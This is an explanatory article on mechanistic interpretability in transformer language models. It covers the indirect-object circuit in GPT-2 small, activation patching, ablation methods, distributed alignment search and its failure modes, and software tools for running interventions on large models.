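# Finding and checking circuits in large AI models, and whether a model can be fully explained

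## What a circuit is and why large models make circuits hard to find

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts interact. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start a large language model with random parameters and give it an enormous amount of text. After each guess at the next word, an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

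Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* notes that researchers can read every parameter and record how every component responds to any prompt, far more data than a neuroscientist gets from a brain. But reading these numbers does not show how the model will respond to a new prompt.

Sharkey and colleagues list practical reasons to want explanations of a model: monitoring it for dangerous reasoning, changing its behaviour by editing its internals, and predicting what it will do in untested situations. They also hope to learn from models that outperform people, for instance at predicting protein structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason specific to safety, which is that a behavioural test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

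### One prompt through a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors. One example uses GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has fourteen, counting the comma. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each position in the prompt then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small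 model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the update is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

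Each layer of a transformer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the original embedding plus what every layer added. Researchers can therefore examine each term's contribution, which makes transformers comparatively easy to break into parts.

Attention moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, with twelve working in parallel in each layer. At a given position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the "value" vectors from the same positions. After one more matrix multiplication, it adds the result to the residual stream at the position that computed the query. Where a head reads from is computed separately from what it copies. At the final "to", for example, a head might put most of its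 weight on "Mary" and copy which name it is.

The MLP processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of those entries and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream.

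After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. For this prompt, the quantity of interest is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of the same kind. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score on 99.3% of these prompts.

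### Nodes, edges and circuits

We can draw all of this arithmetic as a graph, called the model's computational graph. Each node is a computing unit, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron, and each edge is a path by which one unit's output reaches another. The graph is dense because later layers can read everything a head writes into the residual stream, so each head has an edge to every head in every later layer.

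A circuit is a small part of a model's computational graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. This claim is a hypothesis, so it can be wrong or incomplete.

The behaviour also needs a definition, which usually consists of a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*). In the Mary-and-John case, Wang and colleagues generated prompts from fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The correct answer was the name that is not the subject of the last clause, and the main measure was the logit difference. To run a circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Then they checked how much of the logit difference remained.

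### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification. One simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues, a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that 26 of the 144 heads carry out something like this procedure, and sorted those heads into seven groups.

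| Group | Heads | Where they write | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went", the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the word that follows it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and produce the same signal by another route |
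| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |

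The team found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They swapped in activations from sentences with other names to see which heads directly changed the logit difference, then looked for the heads that influenced those, and kept repeating this step. They also tested what each group of heads does. The name movers, for example, put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average. In a separate test of copying, the input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

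The S-inhibition heads carry two pieces of information: which name occurred twice, and where it first stood. To separate the two, the team fed in signals from sentences in which one or both were wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\mathrm{tok}},$$

where $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ (position) and $S_{\mathrm{tok}}$ (name) equal 1 for a correct signal and −1 for an inverted one. With both inverted, GPT-2 small favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". So the model relies mostly on a pointer to a place in the sentence, and less on the name itself.

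The team found some features that an engineer would not have designed. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. They guessed that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. The negative name movers work against the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer, so knowing a component's job in one setting is not enough to know its job in another.

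The team also tested a prediction of this explanation. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the share of prompts on which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. The team concedes that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, but the result is still some evidence for the explanation.

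The circuit is a partial account of how GPT-2 small does the task. It kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when run alone. The team did not investigate the MLP layers, although knocking out every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task. The result also dates from 2022, and GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than that year's leading models. It remains a standard test case because many later methods have tried to recover the circuit or improve on it.

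### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as their nodes. A finer-grained explanation needs smaller units, and neurons are the obvious candidate. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A label for such a neuron is either wrong or useless. Attention heads can also be polysemantic.

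Researchers therefore speak of features, the concept-like units of a model's computation. A feature is often a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict that the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. They caution that even if a researcher finds a direction that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

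The superposition hypothesis proposes that neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A space of *n* dimensions can fit only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks a little like several others being slightly active. If most features are absent most of the time, the interference is rare and does little harm.

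Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five features with two numbers and then recover them. A network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but represented more of them, along overlapping directions, when they were rarely active. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Researchers still dispute how well superposition describes large models, and how well sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate overlapping features, recover the features.

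### What gets harder as models grow

The most visible difficulty is the number of parts and connections. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 possible edges from one head to a head in a later layer, before counting MLPs or token positions. The same design with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, would have 656,640. Size is not the only factor. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models and found compact circuits of one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, and more diffuse circuits in models of comparable size without it.

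Human time is scarcer than computing power. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, even though their method captured only a fraction of the computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this shortage of human time the "interpretability labor bottleneck".

Choosing the units of a circuit also gets harder. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) predicts that larger models will hold more features in superposition and spread the causes of each output token over many heads, so an explanation in terms of heads or neurons may miss most of what matters.

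Large models also have a great many behaviours, and each new one studied needs its own carefully matched prompts. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit discovery has largely stayed within a small set of standard tasks because these prompts take so much work to build. Most methods also explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues observe, while much of what people care about in current models takes place over a long answer.

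Finally, it is hard to check whether a circuit is right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the field has neither a ground truth to compare against nor an agreed measure of quality. Even the indirect-object circuit looks different under different tests. Zhang and colleagues found that it matched GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right but reproduced only about 15% of the model's mistakes. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked only for the smallest set of heads that can carry the answer over from another prompt. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small. They repeated the search on ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in random seed. All ten did the task with at least 91% accuracy, but the smallest sets found ranged from one head to five.

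## Changing a model's internal activations to test what causes what

An attention head can hold information that the rest of the model never uses, so reading activations cannot show what produces an answer. To find out, researchers change an activation, let the model finish its computation and see whether the output changes. The standard form of this experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure along these lines:

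1. Choose a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
2. Write a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs only in what matters for it, such as "The Louvre is in".
3. Choose a metric, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
4. Run the model on one of the prompts and save its activations.
5. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value. Later layers then compute with the new value.
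6. Compare the metric with its value in the two unpatched runs, and repeat for the next activation.

### Choosing the prompts and the metric

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching between the English prompt and its Italian translation locates the parts that track the language. The experiment cannot detect how the model handles anything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country a politician leads. This swap reveals components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that represent the fact that the answer is a country.

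Building good prompt pairs takes work. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models determine whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. They generated 20,000 pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Neither prompt has a single right answer, so their metric was the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of nouns for things. Filtering left 9,532 pairs that suited all four of their models, but each model showed the intended preference on both prompts in only 45% to 50% of them. As is normal practice, they searched for circuits using only the pairs where the model showed the intended preference on both prompts, so the resulting circuit describes the model when it succeeds.

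Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other metrics because components add to the residual stream, and these additions carry through to the logits almost linearly. A component's effect on probability is less consistent, since adding 2 to the answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed. Accuracy is worse for exploration because a component can matter a good deal without changing any answer from wrong to right.

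### How much of the gap a patch recovers

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 2.5. The patch has recovered this share of the gap:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.5}{5.0} = 0.7.$$

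A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Small positive scores can be misleading. If a patch breaks the model so that it prefers neither answer, the logit difference rises from −1.0 to 0 and the patch scores 0.2. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking each answer's logit separately.

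The same ratio, applied to a whole circuit, is the usual faithfulness score. Punzo and colleagues copied the clean values of all of a circuit's edges into the corrupted run at once and left the other edges unchanged. They looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the gap. That circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. Circuits made of randomly chosen edges scored at least 85 percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the chosen edges matter, although faithfulness scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one.

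### Two heads and two directions

The example above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. An activation can pass one test and fail the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why.

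Take two heads, A and B, and the same logit differences as before. In an OR arrangement, either head can do the whole job alone. In an AND arrangement, the model needs both. Patching one head at a time gives these results:

| Arrangement | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either head is enough | 4.0, so each head seems to do everything | 4.0, so neither head seems to matter |
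| AND: the model needs both | −1.0, so neither head seems to matter | −1.0, so each head seems to do everything |

If either of two heads is enough to produce the behavior (an OR), a researcher who patches one head at a time, and only from the corrupted run into the clean run, will miss both. If both heads are needed (an AND), a researcher who patches them one at a time only from the clean run into the corrupted run will miss them. Even the direction that detects the heads overstates their shares, because each head is assigned the full gap between the two runs and the scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

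A researcher who already suspects that pair of heads can settle the question by patching both together. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Both arrangements occur in real transformers: backup heads behave roughly like an OR, and a head that depends on an earlier head's output behaves like an AND.

Patching late in the network can lead to a related mistake. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". On a corrupted prompt, restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer, because that value already includes the effects of earlier steps. Restoring only the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. A successful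 denoising patch late in the model therefore shows where the answer passes through, but the answer may have been computed much earlier.

### Patching a single path

Patching a head changes the input to every later layer, so the result does not show which later component made use of the change. Head A might affect the output only through head B. Or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies it. Ordinary patching cannot separate these cases. Path patching can, because it changes one component's input to another and blocks the other routes. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect-object circuit backwards from the output, in these steps:

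1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. Record what the receiving component would now compute.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, set only the receiving component to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

In this version, the MLP layers recompute their outputs in the second step, so an effect that travels from one head to another through an MLP counts as direct. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the head's direct effect on the logits.

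*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general way to state and test claims about where in a model a behaviour arises. The technique requires many experiments because each pair of sender and receiver is tested separately. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole layers, moving to smaller parts, and using path patching last. In large models, researchers often replace the early patching sweeps with gradient-based estimates.

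### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and there are three common choices of what to put in its place.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to test what the model does without it. The method needs no second prompt or reference data, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Training adapts later layers to the component's usual output, so replacing that output with zero can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour under study.

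Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. This removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, so it suited the indirect-object prompts, which used fixed sentence templates. But the average can be a value the model never produces, as when a head writes +5 half the time and −5 the other half, which gives a mean of 0.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value on another input, so it is the same as noising when that input is a matched corrupted prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that the main argument for this method is that the replacement is a value the component actually takes, whereas zeros and means can both push the model too far from its normal activations. However, the result depends on which other input is chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching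 between matched prompts over zero or mean ablation in most situations.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on a true statement and $a'$ on a matching false one. Overwriting the activation with a value $v$ delivers a "dose" of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, −1 if it takes its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. With $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$, a dataset mean of 2.2 gives a dose of 0.2, close to neutral. Zero ablation gives −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. For another pair with activations of 3 and 2.8, the same mean gives a dose of −7. The same ablation can therefore give different prompts very different doses, none of which the researcher chose.

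### Testing a hypothesised variable

The methods so far test whether a component matters, while an interchange intervention tests whether the model computes a particular variable. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour, swaps the variable's value between two inputs in the algorithm, and checks whether a matching swap inside the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

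*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two-digit addition as an example. The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a variable for whether to carry a one. The base input is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source input is 18 + 11, which does not. Putting the source's carry value into the base calculation changes the answer from 91 to 81. If some part of the network holds the carry variable, copying that part's activations from the source run into the base run should also produce 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

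The variable may not sit in any single neuron or head. Distributed alignment search looks for it in a combination of directions instead. It learns a rotation matrix $R$, swaps a few coordinates of the rotated activations, and rotates back:

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Here $D$ is a matrix that selects the coordinates to swap, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The model's parameters stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the patched model gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. A test on new pairs then gives the interchange intervention accuracy. A variant called Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains. The restriction to rotations matters because a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm.

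Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the search to the indirect-object task. They looked for where the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero) reached about 70% accuracy. No single head in that layer scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. Earlier experiments on whole heads had identified those two heads, but these results suggest that the position signal is spread over more of the layer.

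### Activations the model never produces

All these experiments rely on the assumption that a patched model still works in its usual way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this assumption fails in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The researchers measured such departures from the usual activations in real models for three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

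Some departures from normal activations do no harm. For example, a change has no effect on the rest of the computation if the next weight matrix multiplies it by zero. Other departures can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that separates class A from class B, and shifted class B inputs by the average difference between the classes. The network switched its answer to A, but for one of the two kinds of class B input, it did so through a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. When they moved the patched activation back into the normal range for class A, the switch disappeared.

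A researcher can look for this problem by comparing patched activations with natural ones and repeating the patch in other contexts. In another toy example, a patch was harmless in one context but changed the answer in a different one. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to distributed alignment search for producing activations that differ from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. They say this reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

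### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant if other components compensate for its loss. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads compensated for the removal of the name movers. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed both groups of heads together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects, and an excess like this is a sign of compensation.

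However, an ablation can leave the output unchanged for more than one reason. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to distinguish two of them. In self-repair, a later component restores the missing signal. In erasure, a later component was already cancelling the signal, so removing the signal doesn't affect the output.

Gong and colleagues find backup heads by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the name movers were replaced in the first step by other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score was about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

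Why models compensate is less clear. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the effect to the rescaling in layer normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They argue that most compensation is no reaction at all. In their account, a later component's contribution follows a straight line,

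$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose given to the earlier component. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later component pushes against the earlier one even in the intact model, and ablation merely releases that pressure. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses left out of the fit.

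This is a better explanation than a backup that somehow detects damage, but most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes.

Other evidence suggests that components oppose one another in ordinary use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. Removing a layer from such a model also removes the next layer's correction of it, so the net change understates what the removed layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism cannot account for its backup heads.

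### Subspace patches and dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a more specific objection to patching along learned directions. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always $x$. The first value has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

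Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Yet the third value, which normally carries the input to the output, has not changed. The first value, which is disconnected from the output, differed between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to activate the dormant second value.

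In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name position at layer 8, once in the MLP and once in the residual stream. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again.

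| What they patched | Logit difference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The results support the direction in the residual stream. Patching the direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect even though patching the whole layer does not, and most of that effect depends on the disconnected part. Comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the full component can reveal this problem with little compute.

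Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that real representations vary in many directions and that some of this variation will naturally fall where the next layer ignores it, so a good direction can also have a disconnected part. They tried to prove this with the toy network's third value, which actually carries the signal. After they removed its disconnected part, the same patch from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on patching with the shortened vector that remains. If that vector is rescaled to unit length, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, the patch gives 5 again.

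Wu and colleagues' other points are stronger. They argue that a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find the variable, and they point out that when the logit difference falls by about 50%, the probability may move only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a partial effect can still matter, because several components often share a signal. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, for learning a direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just reproduce the answer from the source prompt. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

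An addition experiment by Sutter and colleagues suggests that the objection can apply even without disconnected directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a search limited to rotations could not reliably locate the carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a direction that controlled the tens digit well. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that compensation could have hidden some of the damage, but the model seems to make little use of those dimensions when it adds.

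They also used this kind of map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule. In both cases, the map had combined a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output. Plots of the two dimensions showed that the prompts for the gender rule and the carry variable differed along one axis, while the output changed along a perpendicular axis. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the prompts already lay in the region that produces their own answer.

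## Running interventions on large models with current software

A program that runs a language model normally discards each internal activation once later layers have used it. Software for patching and ablation has to do four more things:

- give each internal site a name, such as "the output of the MLP in layer 16"
- save the activation at that site
- overwrite it during the forward pass (the computation from prompt to logits)
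- return gradients, which estimate how much a small change at the site would change the output

Most open models run on PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Its basic mechanism for interventions is the hook, a function that a researcher attaches to a component of the model. PyTorch calls the function whenever the component runs, and the function can copy or replace the component's input or output. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one MLP layer to 10 at the last token inverts the meaning of the output, so the model produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". With plain hooks, this intervention takes six lines of code.

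Hooks are enough for a small model on one GPU. Dedicated tools save work when a researcher wants to run the same experiment on many models, or on a model too large for the available hardware.

### The main tools in 2026

TransformerLens originally re-implemented each supported model in one shared transformer design, so code written for GPT-2 also worked on other models. But every new architecture took a lot of work, and any departure from the original could introduce bugs. The new version, described in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), instead keeps the original model code from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, and attaches hooks with uniform names to it. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

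The nnsight library works with any PyTorch model. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or changes internal values, and nnsight runs that code during the forward pass. The same code can run on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service funded by the US National Science Foundation, by changing one setting. NDIF keeps models loaded on its GPUs and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy of a model, without letting one user's changes affect another's results. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the hosted models. In a 2024 test by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, running remotely saved time for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

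In pyvene, a researcher describes an intervention in a configuration, and the library attaches the hooks. Pyvene can also run on top of nnsight. The same 2024 study compared pyvene, nnsight and TransformerLens on models of up to 8.5 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, all three took about a third of a second to patch a batch of 32 indirect-object prompts. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model and the other two about 6, probably because the older TransformerLens converted the weights to its own format. Speed is therefore little reason to prefer one over another for local work on small models.

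The circuit-tracer library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open version of the method behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. The user loads a model together with its transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLP layers using sparse features, and enters a prompt. The library estimates which features contributed to the next token, draws the graph, and lets the user change any feature to test the explanation. In one test, Gemma-2 2B normally continued the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers set the features they had associated with Spanish to −2 times their usual values, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

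Neuronpedia is a website for exploring models without writing code. A feature's page shows the texts that activate it most strongly, usually with a label written by a language model. Visitors can also steer some models and generate attribution graphs for a few small ones. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention. By November 2026, Neuronpedia covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models. It also hosts demonstrations on larger models. One from *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reads out concepts from the intermediate layers of Qwen3.6-27B.

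These tools are slow compared with the inference engines that companies use to serve models. An engine such as vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one forward pass and spreads the work over several processes. It normally returns only the output, so a researcher cannot easily tell where a given prompt's activations are. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) describes a plugin that finds them by reading vLLM's internal record of which tokens belong to which request. The plugin can then save activations from one prompt while steering another in the same pass.

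The plugin's developers ran three lie-detection probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on 371 samples using Kimi K2.5, a model of about 1 trillion parameters. This took under four and a half minutes on four machines. On the 30-billion-parameter OPT-30B, the plugin extracted activations 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens and 10.6 times faster than the nnsight version available at the time. The developers had tuned the plugin on the same cluster, which may have favoured it, and a newer nnsight version matched its speed on one GPU.

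| Tool | Demonstrated on models up to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 30 billion parameters (OPT-30B) | Version 3.0 launched without support for splitting a model over several GPUs |
| nnsight with NDIF | 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | Remote users depend on the models and GPU time that NDIF offers |
| pyvene | 8.5 billion (Gemma-7B), in the 2024 comparison | Has no remote service of its own |
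| circuit-tracer | 14 billion (Qwen3), in the 2025 paper | Needs transcoders trained for the model |
| Neuronpedia | 27 billion (Qwen3.6) | Offers only the models and features that someone has uploaded |
| vLLM-Lens | About 1 trillion (Kimi K2.5) | Reads and changes only the residual stream |

Researchers can therefore already run some experiments on the largest models, mainly reading and steering the residual stream. Finding a circuit requires much more, including access to individual heads and neurons and often gradients, so running the plugin on Kimi K2.5 does not show that anyone can trace a circuit in that model.

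### How much space the activations take

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a residual stream of width 8,192. A researcher who saves the residual stream once per layer, at two bytes a number, needs

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.3 MB for every token. If each MLP layer has 28,672 neurons, saving their activations takes

$$80 \times 28{,}672 \times 2 = 4{,}587{,}520 \text{ bytes},$$

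which is 3.5 times as much.

| What the researcher saves | 1 token | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one site per layer | 1.3 MB | 1.3 GB | 131 GB |
| MLP neurons | 4.6 MB | 4.6 GB | 459 GB |

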